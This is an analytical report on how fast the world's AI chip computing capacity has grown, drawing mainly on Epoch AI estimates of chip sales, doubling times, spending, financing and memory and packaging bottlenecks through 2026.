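Other companies disclose less, so Epoch AI uses a different method for each. The table shows each company's share of the capacity sold through September 2025, calculated from the January 2026 version of the database.

| Designer | Share of capacity | Main evidence for the number of chips |
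|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 64% | Reported AI revenue and estimated prices |
| Google | 17% | Revenue of its supplier Broadcom and estimated prices |
| Amazon | 9% | Two large data-centre campuses, scaled up |
| AMD | 6% | Partly disclosed revenue and estimated prices |
| Huawei | 3% | Estimates by outside analysts |

Google designs its TPUs but buys them from the chip company Broadcom. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI chips and networking in its 2024 fiscal year, and its executives said that about 65% to 70% of this came from custom AI chips. After subtracting about $1 billion that Meta spent, You and colleagues attribute $7 billion to $7.5 billion to Google. To estimate the price of each chip, they add up the costs of the processor, memory, packaging and assembly, and assume that Broadcom keeps about 60% of the price as gross profit. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would then sell for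 $2,500. Outside estimates for the newest TPU range from $8,000 to $13,000. The same spending would buy over 60% more chips at the lower price than at the higher one.

AMD said it had more than $5 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2024, but it usually combines that figure with revenue from server processors. Analysts' estimates for Huawei vary widely, and Epoch AI chooses among them. For 2025, SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, projected about 650,000 of Huawei's more advanced 910C chips. The brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000, and the US Commerce Department estimated only 200,000 Huawei AI chips of all types. Epoch AI used 600,000 for the 910C, close to SemiAnalysis's projection, because SemiAnalysis had published the most detailed work.

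### Checks against company disclosures

Epoch AI gives 90% intervals where it can, and most extend about 1.5x in either direction from the central estimate. It is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon. Both companies have disclosed totals that can be used to check this ranking.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation, called Hopper, and 3 million Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These differences partly cancel in the total number of chips, but a Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 times as much as an H100, so Huang's figures imply about 8% more capacity than the model in H100-equivalents. His figures also imply slightly faster growth, because Nvidia sold the Blackwell chips later.

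The error for Amazon was much larger. Epoch AI had estimated that Amazon's two largest campuses for the AI company Anthropic contained about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, and that these were roughly half of all Trainium2s. That gave a total of 2.5 million by the end of 2025. In February 2026, Amazon disclosed 1.4 million, so the estimate was about 1.8 times the disclosed figure.

This hardly affects the world total. A Trainium2 counts as about two thirds of an H100, so the extra 1.1 million chips added about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, or 4% of the capacity in the January database. An error of the same proportion for Nvidia would have affected the total far more, but Huang's figures make one unlikely.

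### A doubling time of seven months

Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the capacity sold in each quarter since the start of 2022. Sales grew 3.3x a year (90% interval: 2.7x to 4.1x), doubling every seven months (interval: six to eight).

Epoch AI calculated this interval from how closely quarterly sales follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so it captures little of the uncertainty from errors that affect many quarters in the same way. For example, if every Nvidia price estimate were 20% too low, estimated sales of Nvidia's chips would be too high throughout but would grow at the same rate. If the price estimates became gradually worse, the growth rate would be wrong, but the interval might be no wider.

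The quarterly figures are also less independent than they look. Epoch AI converts fiscal quarters into calendar quarters by assuming that sales are constant within each fiscal quarter, which smooths the changes. For Huawei, and for Amazon in 2024, the database repeats the same number for several quarters. It lists 125,000 Trainium2 chips in every quarter of 2024, although Amazon only launched the chip late that year.

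Adding up the database by year shows how far growth in sales differs from growth in the stock.

| Period | Capacity sold, millions of H100-equivalents | Total sold since the start of 2022, millions |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2023 | 1.29 | 1.57 |
| 2024 | 5.31 | 6.88 |
| First three quarters of 2025 | 9.66 | 16.54 |

Comparing twelve-month periods is fairer than comparing the last three quarters in the table with all of 2024. From October 2023 to September 2024, the five companies sold 3.94 million H100-equivalents. In the next twelve months, they sold 11.56 million, or 2.9x as many. Over the same year, the total sold since 2022 grew 3.3x, from 4.98 million to 16.54 million.

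Sales in the year to September 2025 made up 70% of the total at that point, and 1/(1 − 0.70) is 3.3, so the two growth factors are consistent. They imply that sales doubled in just under eight months and the stock in seven. Epoch AI derived its seven-month doubling time from sales, but for that year it fits the stock better. This is a coincidence, because the fitted trend covers almost four years.

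Most of the growth came from better chips. In the third quarter of 2022, Nvidia sold about 221,000 AI chips with an average performance of a third of an H100. Three years later, it sold 1.03 million with an average of 2.3 H100-equivalents. The number of chips sold grew 1.7x a year, and their average performance grew 1.9x. Performance rose so quickly because Nvidia released two new generations in that time, moving from the A100 to the H100 and then to Blackwell.

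The rate also depends on using arithmetic speed as the unit. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a March 2026 finding that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips, the rate at which they can fetch data from their own memory, had grown 4.1x a year, which means it doubled about every six months.

### A stock that starts at zero

The database contains no chips sold before 2022, so a running total of its sales starts from zero and overstates the stock's early growth. Epoch AI earlier estimated that Nvidia's installed chips had 3.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s of 16-bit capacity at the end of 2021, or about 0.33 million H100-equivalents. This is more than all the capacity the database records for 2022.

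| Date | Total sold since 2022, millions | Growth over the previous year | Total with Nvidia's older chips, millions | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 0.28 | – | 0.61 | – |
| End of 2023 | 1.57 | 5.6x | 1.90 | 3.1x |
| End of 2024 | 6.88 | 4.4x | 7.21 | 3.8x |
| September 2025 | 16.54 | 3.3x | 16.87 | 3.2x |

The stock's growth seems to slow every year, from 5.6x to 3.3x, if we leave out the older chips, but it rises and then falls when we include them. This correction is incomplete because it omits older chips from Google and the other designers, but by 2025 the missing chips have little effect on the total or its growth.

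The older chips also help explain the difference between Epoch AI's two doubling times. When the database's Nvidia sales are added to the 0.33 million from before 2022, the total stock of Nvidia chips grew 1.8x in 2022, 2.8x in 2023 and 3.0x in 2024, or about 2.5x a year on average. Sales grew 4.1x in 2023 and 3.0x in 2024, and the stock grew more slowly because it lagged this surge. The stock's average growth is close to the 2.3x a year in the first estimate, even though it is calculated from the database with the faster headline rate.

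The two estimates of Nvidia's running capacity at the end of 2024 are close, at 3.9 million and 3.8 million H100-equivalents. The second assumes that chips take three months to install, so it adds the 3.45 million H100-equivalents sold through September 2024 in the database to the older 0.33 million. Both estimates rely on Nvidia's revenue, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The two estimates also disagree about when the growth happened. In the first estimate, the stock of Nvidia chips grew 2.6x in 2022 and 1.7x in 2023. In the database, it grew more in 2023, when the H100 became widely available. The database is probably more accurate about timing because its mix of chips comes from Nvidia's comments on each quarter's sales. In the first estimate, the mix is inferred from a small share of clusters, whose owners may have announced their chips long after buying them.

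### Missing designers before 2024

The database covers Nvidia from the beginning of 2022 and Google from the end of that year, but AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. Chips from those three companies therefore first appear as new growth, although all three had sold or used AI chips before. Epoch AI considers the effect on its growth estimate minimal.

Epoch AI cites 10% as the upper limit of the three companies' share of early 2024 production, but its own January table gives them 25% in the first quarter of that year, or 232,000 of 925,000 H100-equivalents. This includes Amazon's Trainium2, which had not yet launched, but the share is still 18% without it. Total recorded sales rose 73% from the previous quarter, while sales by Nvidia and Google alone rose 30%.

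Gaps in the sales data noticeably affect the trend. The first quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2025 contain only part of Nvidia's sales. Without those two quarters, the same kind of trend fitted to the 14 in between shows recorded sales growing 3.9x a year. Nvidia's sales, the only ones that cover all 14 quarters, grow 3.3x a year.

Epoch AI's published rate for all designers is also 3.3x, lower than the 3.9x from the complete quarters. Epoch AI may have included the two partial quarters, which lowers the trend to 3.4x, or it may have used a slightly different version of the table. In the last quarter of 2025, one of the partial quarters, the database includes less than a month of Nvidia's sales and nothing from AMD, so sales appear to fall sharply.

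The published rate of 3.3x a year looks reasonable for the period as a whole. The missing chip designers make growth look too fast, but the incomplete final quarter makes it look too slow, and Nvidia's more consistent record supports the published figure. However, that rate covers the whole period since 2022, including the surge of 2023. Epoch AI now estimates growth of 2.5x a year since 2024.

### Chips not yet installed and chips already retired

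The database total also includes chips not yet installed and chips already retired. The uninstalled chips matter much more. Chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 made up 24% of the total in September, and many of them may not have been running yet. If owners had scrapped every chip sold in 2022 and 2023, the total would have fallen by less than 10%.

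## Slower growth in chip sales since 2024

In October 2026, Epoch AI changed its estimate of the doubling time from seven months to nine. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You explain the change in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, a short analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. They found that the computing capacity sold each quarter grew about 6x in 2023, a rate at which sales double in under five months, and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024.

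The new figure, like the older one, describes production. The stock tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6x in the year to mid-2026. These rates are compatible and provide weak evidence that production growth slowed a little further in 2026. The capacity to run AI agents has grown much faster, because newer chips have improved more in memory and communication than in peak arithmetic.

### How one trend line gave seven months

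The seven-month figure comes from an exponential trend with a single growth rate, so it averages over any changes in growth since 2022. The January 2026 edition of Epoch AI's chip sales database shows large changes in that period.

| Period | Growth in quarterly sales | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 to Q4 2022 | 1.3x | 1.6x |
| Q4 2022 to Q4 2023 | 5.9x | 5.9x |
| Q4 2023 to Q1 2024 | 1.7x | – |
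| Q1 2024 to Q3 2025 | 4.2x | 2.6x |
| Q2 2022 to Q3 2025 | 55x | 3.4x |

Chip sales grew by an average of 3.4x a year over the whole period, close to the 3.3x that Epoch AI published. But growth was far below that average in 2022, far above it in 2023, and below it again from 2024. Designers sold 3.9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, quarterly sales would be 12.8 million at Epoch AI's rate, but 9.7 million at the slower rate since 2024.

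The jump at the start of 2024 is partly an artefact, because the database includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from that quarter. A trend starting in that quarter avoids the problem, since it covers the same five designers throughout. Nvidia's own sales growth also slowed, from 5.8x in the year to the fourth quarter of 2023 to 2.6x a year from early 2024 to the third quarter of 2025.

Nvidia's H100 led the surge, which followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, according to Epoch AI. Part of the surge came from a one-time switch from older chips to the H100. In the fourth quarter of 2022, H100s made up 19% of the AI chips Nvidia sold. A year later, the H100 and the H800, its version for the Chinese market, made up 95%. Over that year, the number of chips Nvidia sold grew 2.7x and their average performance grew 2.2x. By then, few of the chips sold were older models, so average performance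 could not rise much again until the Blackwell generation arrived in late 2024.

The older rate was already widely cited when Epoch AI revised it. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts growth in computing capacity at 3.3x a year and the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s.

### Further slowing, or a gap between generations

Juniewicz and You see some evidence that growth has continued to slow since 2024. The slowdown is not statistically significant, and they suggest it may reflect a lull between two generations of chips. Nvidia had recently begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of the fiscal quarter that ended in July 2026.

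A change in growth is hard to detect in such a short record. The period from the start of 2024 to mid-2026 covers only about ten quarters, and each quarterly figure is an uncertain estimate.

A temporary slowdown would fit the uneven pace at which chips have improved. Epoch AI estimates from quarterly spending on AI chips that performance per dollar has risen by an average of 49% a year since 2023. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending.

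Spending has risen more steadily. Nvidia's AI sales in dollars more than quadrupled in 2023 and have since grown about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI. If all spending on AI chips grew at that rate, and performance per dollar improved by its average 49%, production would grow 1.7 × 1.49 = 2.5x a year. This matches the measured rate, though partly by luck, since Nvidia's revenue only approximates total spending. If a gap between chip generations left performance per dollar unchanged, production would grow only 1.7x a year and take 16 months to double. In a year when performance per dollar doubled, production would grow 3.4x.

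By mid-2026, Blackwell had been on sale for more than a year and already made up most of Nvidia's shipments, so a slow period was unsurprising. If this lull fully explains the slowdown, production growth should pick up once the data include Rubin sales. If it doesn't, the slowdown probably has another cause.

### Stock and production in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI published several other growth figures during 2026. Some describe the stock and others production, and they cover different periods.

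| What grew | Stock or production | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of all AI chips | Stock | During 2025 | 3x | 7.6 months |
| Newly installed capacity | Production | 2025 compared with 2024 | 2.7x | 8.4 months |
| Capacity of all AI chips sold | Stock | Q2 2025 to Q2 2026 | 2.6x | 8.7 months |
| Capacity sold per quarter | Production | Since 2024 | 2.5x a year | 9 months |
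| Capacity of TPUs shipped by Broadcom | Production | Q2 to Q3 2026 | 2x | 3 months |

The two figures for 2025 are consistent. According to the January database, designers had sold 6.9 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2024, including 5.3 million that year. If they sold 2.7 times as much in 2025, they added 14.3 million and brought the total to 21.2 million, 3.1 times the total a year earlier. The stock was still growing faster than production after the surge of 2023.

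By mid-2026, growth in the world's computing capacity had slowed to nearly the same rate as growth in chip production, which was 2.5x a year. Capacity grew 3.5x in the year to June 2025, from 3.6 million to 12.6 million H100-equivalents. It grew 2.6x in the next year, which would bring it to about 33 million.

If production had kept growing 2.5x a year after the third quarter of 2025, the stock would have grown 2.8x in the year to June 2026, but it grew only 2.6x. That means designers sold about 20 million H100-equivalents that year, compared with 9 million the year before. Annual production therefore grew only about 2.2x, which fits the further slowing that Juniewicz and You suspect.

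This is weak evidence because it combines a growth rate from late 2026 with sales figures from January, and Epoch AI revised its estimates in between. The largest known revision, to Amazon's Trainium2, makes little difference. Lowering the January figures for that chip in line with Amazon's disclosure still gives about 2.2x growth in annual production. Other revisions could matter more.

In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the stock to grow by about 3x again in 2026, though it noted that growth in spending suggested a range of 2x to 3x. The stock grew from 20–21 million at the end of 2025 to 33 million in June, an annual rate of 2.4x to 2.7x, in the middle of that range.

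### Why Google's chips doubled in a quarter

The combined computing capacity of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, which looks like a sharp acceleration. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs that quarter, up about 65% from the second quarter, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (2026). Capacity grew faster than the number of chips because Broadcom also shifted to more powerful ones, raising the average TPU from about 2.1 to 2.5 H100-equivalents.

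The TPU capacity shipped per quarter grew about 2.5x in the year from the third quarter of 2025, when it was 0.8 million H100-equivalents according to the January database. That is the same rate as the world's production since 2024, and far below the 16x a year that doubling every quarter would produce. In the year ending one quarter earlier, quarterly TPU shipments grew only 1.6x. A single designer's shipments jump when a new model enters mass production, so a growth rate from two neighbouring quarters mostly reflects that timing.

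The same comparison implies that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, barely more than the 780,000 of a year earlier, and that nearly all the growth came from better chips. Broadcom's results make this doubtful. *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代* (2026), an article in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, reports that AI chip revenue for May to July 2026 was $16.7 billion, 3.2 times that of a year earlier, and that shipments of custom AI chips grew more than 3.5x. Those shipments include chips for other customers, such as OpenAI, but deliveries to OpenAI had only just begun. Perhaps the 3.5x refers to the chips' value, not their number. If not, Epoch AI's figures for 2025 may have been too high, in which case TPU capacity grew by more than 2.5x.

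The jump was large enough to affect the world total. Designers sold roughly 6 million H100-equivalents a quarter in the first half of 2026. If sales grow 2.5x a year, they rise 26% each quarter, which is about 1.5 million at that level. Google's chips alone added 1 million between the second and third quarters.

### Capacity for running AI agents

All these figures count peak 8-bit operations. Jason Li's Inference Performance Index instead estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once while running AI agents. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the index and its results in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

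The index assumes that each request to a language model starts with 262,000 tokens (words and word fragments) of earlier text. The model has already processed this text and cached the intermediate results. The chip then processes about 1,000 new tokens.

Such a workload strains a chip's memory more than its ability to do arithmetic. With the cache, the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text, but the chip must read the stored results from memory for each new token. Long conversations can also fill the chip's fast memory, and SemiAnalysis notes that operators then have to move part of the cache to slower memory. The index therefore accounts for the size and speed of a chip's memory, the speed of its links to other chips, and its ability to calculate with fewer bits per number.

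A chip in Nvidia's GB300 system has eight times the agent capacity of an H200, but only about 2.5 times the capacity in peak 8-bit operations. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, the chip stock's agent capacity grew 4.6x (90% interval 4.2x to 5.1x), while its peak capacity grew 2.6x. Agent capacity per unit of peak capacity therefore rose by 77%.

Blackwell chips account for most of the difference. By mid-2026 they provided about 73% of the capacity for running agents but only 50% of peak capacity. Google's TPUv7 provided another 14% of the agent capacity. The result is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that the chips' total memory bandwidth grows 4.0x to 4.5x a year.

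The index is based on hardware specifications and excludes software quality and the design of particular models. Epoch AI compared it with the speed of Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on GB300s. Actual throughput was about half the modelled figure.

An error of that size need not affect the growth rate. If every chip achieved half its modelled throughput, capacity would be half as large in both years and would still have grown 4.6x. Growth would be lower if only the newest chips fell short, perhaps because programmers have had less time to write efficient software for them. If all Blackwell chips achieved half their modelled throughput and all other chips achieved the full amount, capacity in mid-2026 would be 36.5% lower. Capacity would still have grown 2.9x even if the mid-2025 stock had included no Blackwell chips. It did include some, so the correction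 would also lower the starting figure, and growth would be higher than 2.9x. The test on one model therefore casts doubt on the exact figure but does not overturn the main result.

The measured growth also depends on the choice of workload. Requests with much less earlier text would need less memory, so growth in capacity to serve them would probably be closer to the 2.6x for arithmetic. The index does not measure capacity for training models, which is a different workload.

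Growth in agent capacity is likely to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, according to iXBT. If production kept growing at that rate, growth in total capacity would fall from 4.6x a year towards 3.3x, at which capacity doubles every seven months. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, also offers a smaller improvement. A chip in its VR200 system has about 2.2 times the modelled agent capacity of one in a GB300, compared with the eightfold gain from H200 to GB300.

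### A tenfold rise by the end of 2028

In August 2026, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in the New York Times that the world's data centres contained about 20 million AI chips. Citing Epoch AI, they wrote that this number would double roughly every nine months and reach about 200 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028.

The doubling time matches Epoch AI's October estimate, and a tenfold rise does take 30 months at that rate. But the starting figure seems out of date. Designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and about 33 million by mid-2026. At a nine-month doubling time, either figure would grow to between 320 and 330 million by the end of 2028. Growing from 33 million to only 200 million by then would mean doubling every 11 to 12 months.

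The journalists probably took the sales total for the end of 2025 and treated it as the number in August. The projection would be consistent if it counted only running chips and installation took six months. About 20 million H100-equivalents would then have been running in mid-2026, and 200 million would be running at the end of 2028. But the article's world total for March 2024 is 2.4 million, close to the 2.5 million that designers had sold by then, so that total can't reflect a six-month delay.

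A forecast of 200 million could still turn out right, but only if the 2026 slowdown continues. The article's nine-month doubling time does not include any slowdown.

### A six-month doubling time

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a much faster growth rate, which is an assumption and not an estimate from data. The paper is an economic model of an agreement between two rival countries to pause the development of advanced AI. In the model, installed computing capacity doubles every six months (4x a year) and continues to grow during the pause.

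The growth rate of computing capacity affects how long the agreement can last. A country that secretly resumes research later in the pause has more computing capacity to use, so its rival has less time to respond. In Gan's main example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for 18.9 months. With a nine-month doubling time, capacity would take 28 months to grow as much as it does in those 18.9 months. The agreement would probably last longer, but how much longer depends on how slower growth changes the rest of the model.

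The world's stock of AI chips grew 2.6x in the year to mid-2026, much less than four-fold. But Gan defines compute as the chips, data centres and electricity that a single frontier lab runs, and individual labs have grown four-fold in a year. Epoch AI estimates from the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres that the company had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also found that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is faster than the world's stock of chips has grown.

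A lab's computing capacity can grow faster than the world's only if the lab takes a larger share of the world's chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI illustrated this limit by assuming that OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's AI computing capacity and grew 4x a year while the total grew 3x. Their share would reach about 80% within five years, or within three if the total grew only 2.5x a year.

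## Whether chip production can keep growing as fast

The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. To keep up that pace, buyers would have to increase their spending by about two thirds every year. Manufacturers would need enough memory, packaging and advanced silicon, and data centres would need enough power to run the chips. Company plans make another year or two of such growth plausible. Continuing until 2030 would take about 7% of world output and most of the world's advanced chip production.

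### Spending and performance per dollar

Production equals the money buyers spend on chips multiplied by the computing capacity a dollar buys. Therefore

growth factor of production = growth factor of spending × growth factor of performance per dollar.

Epoch AI found that performance per dollar has risen by an average of 49% a year after inflation. If that continues, spending must grow 68% a year (2.5/1.49 = 1.68) for production to grow 2.5x a year. With flat spending, production would grow 49% a year and take 21 months to double instead of nine.

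The 49% estimate has a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, so the required growth in spending could be between 51% and 84% a year. The estimate uses only 12 quarters of data. Epoch AI's quarterly figures, added up by year, show that the mix varies.

| Year | Spending on AI chips, billions of 2025 dollars | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in capacity sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
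| 2023 | 39 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 120 | 3.1x | 1.23x | 3.8x |
| 2025 | 196 | 1.63x | 1.91x | 3.1x |

In 2024 most of the growth came from higher spending. In 2025 getting more computing capacity per dollar contributed more, because buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In the last quarter of 2025, moving all the remaining Nvidia spending to GB300s, the best Blackwell chips in the data, would have raised the average capacity per dollar by only 7%. The average dollar already bought 2.3 times as much capacity as a dollar spent on H100s, which matched what a dollar bought in GB300s. Further gains have to come from the next generation of chips or from lower prices.

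AI chip prices have room to fall. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), roughly a quarter of what buyers paid for AI chips that year. Much of the rest is profit for the designers. Google's TPU v6e provides about 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as a GB300, largely because Google gets its chips at close to manufacturing cost while Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's margin. If buyers moved to such chips, or if competition forced Nvidia to cut its prices, performance per dollar would jump, but that gain could not be repeated once the margin was gone.

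### Spending in 2030

Most of the money comes from a few companies' capital expenditure, which is their spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 plans of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. If this spending grew by 68% a year, it would increase eightfold by 2030, to about $5.8 trillion.

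Epoch AI expects total AI capital expenditure, including that of smaller companies, to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If spending grew eightfold by 2030, it would reach about 7% of world output that year, assuming the world economy grows 3% a year. At the same rates, spending would exceed all of world output in about 2036. Spending growth must therefore slow within a decade unless the economy grows much faster, though this calculation doesn't show when.

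Much of this money does not buy chips. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of Alphabet's investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centres. Across the industry, less than half of the money went to AI chips. Buyers worldwide spent about $51 billion on them in the third quarter of 2025, while the capital expenditure of the four largest companies alone was $113 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

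Part of each year's budget also goes to data centres and power equipment for later years. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel says Google's 2026 spending includes deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029 and construction of data centres for 2027. Chip purchases can keep rising for a while after capital expenditure levels off, because the buildings and power supply already exist.

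Planned spending for 2027 is close to what 2.5x growth in production would require, but only if newer buyers are included. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest companies will probably spend about $1 trillion. That would be 37% more than in 2026, enough for production to grow only about 2x at the average improvement in performance per dollar. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to raise its investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which summarizes Financial Times reporting. With SpaceX included, total spending would rise by between 56% and 76%, a range that includes the 68% needed for 2.5x growth.

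### Paying for more than cash flow covers

Capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70% a year since GPT-4 came out in 2023. Their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before any investment, has grown only 23% a year. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of that year. From then on, the companies could keep increasing investment at the same rate only by using savings, borrowing or selling shares.

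The third-quarter results fit this forecast. Free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, was −$33.5 billion at Amazon, −$9.1 billion at Alphabet and −$2.1 billion at Meta, more than offsetting Microsoft's $18.6 billion. If the trend had continued, Alphabet's free cash flow would have turned negative only in early 2027, and Meta's in the second half of that year. A single quarter can mislead, though. A European fine and the cost of stocking up on TPU systems for sale both reduced Alphabet's figure. Over the previous twelve months, the four companies together still had free cash flow of $62 billion, 70% less than a year earlier.

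Simple arithmetic supports the view that money will run out first. Suppose capital expenditure and cash flow at the four largest companies are about equal in 2026 and both keep growing on trend. In 2028 the companies would spend $2.1 trillion and generate $1.1 trillion in cash, so they would have to raise about $1 trillion in one year. The Information also describes capital as the primary bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and puts the investment needed to meet projected demand in 2030 at nearly $7 trillion. But if the four largest companies' spending kept growing 68% a year, they alone would spend over $12 trillion from 2027 to 2030.

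Investors have started to react to the spending, but they seem to object mainly when it grows faster than revenue. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its third-quarter results, reducing its market value by $500 billion. But Alphabet's search business had also slowed, and Microsoft's shares rose after it announced both heavy spending and 48% growth in its cloud business.

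Borrowing can cover the gap for some time. Bank of America's high estimate for 2027 implies a cash shortfall of about $163 billion. The five companies that Epoch AI studied issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

Even younger companies can borrow heavily. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind that programme and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Of that debt, $34.5 billion pays for over a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip supplier Broadcom covers losses on $30 billion of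 the debt. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

This is good evidence that lenders will accept some risk on an AI company's future revenue. It is weaker evidence that they would lend on a much larger scale, because 87% of the chip debt depends on Broadcom's guarantee. Broadcom and its financial partners want to support more than 20 gigawatts in the same way by 2028. If guarantees grew in proportion, they could total as much as $600 billion, and suppliers would face the largest claims when demand for their chips was collapsing.

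If lenders do lose patience, production would keep growing but more slowly. The table assumes that performance per dollar rises 49% a year throughout.

| Growth in spending on chips | Growth in production | Doubling time | Production in 2030 compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% a year | 2.5x a year | 9 months | 39x |
| 37%, Fitzgerald's expectation for 2027 | 2.0x a year | 12 months | 17x |
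| 23%, in line with cash flow | 1.8x a year | 14 months | 11x |
| None | 1.5x a year | 21 months | 5x |

### Memory and packaging

Making an AI chip requires three main inputs. Logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, come mostly from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory hold the model's numbers and deliver them quickly. Advanced packaging joins the dies and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Manufacturers make the dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and package them with the memory about eight weeks before, so a shortage can take months to show up in sales.

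Epoch AI estimated how much of each component Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used in 2025.

| Component | Share used by the four designers | Growth in world supply |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | Over 90% | 2.6x in 2024, 1.9x in 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Over 90% | 1.9x in 2025, by value |
| Advanced logic dies | About 12% | – |

A later estimate puts their share of packaging somewhat lower, at 80% to 85%. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but it is also the best example of a limit that eased in response to demand. TSMC's packaging capacity rose from roughly 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, or 2.2x a year. At that pace, each packaged wafer would need to carry only 14% more computing capacity a year for production to grow 2.5x a year.

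Memory then became the bottleneck, and Epoch AI expects it to remain so through 2027. All three suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, have effectively sold out. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the machines in them. Epoch AI found that memory's share of the four designers' component spending rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, partly because each new chip contains more memory.

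American designers also gained some memory that had previously gone to China. Samsung alone shipped about $1.4 billion of it to Chinese customers in December 2024, equal to 8% of that year's world market, shortly before new American export controls blocked those sales. The four designers' share of supply jumped in the following quarter, and by the second half of 2025 they were using nearly all of the supply. Since they can take almost nothing more from other buyers, their memory supply can now grow only as fast as the three manufacturers add capacity.

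Designers could make the memory supply go further by putting less memory on each chip relative to its arithmetic speed. They already do this to some extent. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB of memory per H100-equivalent, and the B300 has about 115 GB. Further reductions would keep the count of H100-equivalents growing but make chips less suited to running AI agents. A memory shortage may therefore reduce useful capacity more than it reduces that count.

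### Growth that can happen only once

AI chips used only about 12% of advanced logic dies in 2025. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment used most of the rest. AI chip designers can get more dies by outbidding these customers, without waiting for new plants. Their supply can be written as

dies for AI chips = all advanced dies × the share that goes to AI.

Total chip production can grow for as long as manufacturers build plants. Growth in computing capacity that comes from using a larger share of that production is temporary, because the share can't exceed 100%.

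An example shows how long production might keep growing 2.5x a year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of AI progress, assumes that better designs increase performance by 1.35x a year. If that gain applies to each unit of silicon, production needs 2.5/1.35 = 1.85x as much silicon every year. If the world's supply of advanced dies grows 20% a year (an illustrative figure), the share going to AI must grow 1.85/1.2 = 1.54x a year. Starting from 12% in 2025, that share would reach 29% in 2027, 44% in 2028 and 100% by about 2030.

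Production figures would show steady growth of 2.5x a year, with little sign of a slowdown, until designers ran out of dies to take from other buyers. Growth would then fall to 1.2 × 1.35 = 1.6x a year, and production would double every 17 months instead of every nine. In practice the slowdown would start earlier and be more gradual, because phone makers would pay more per die as their supply shrank.

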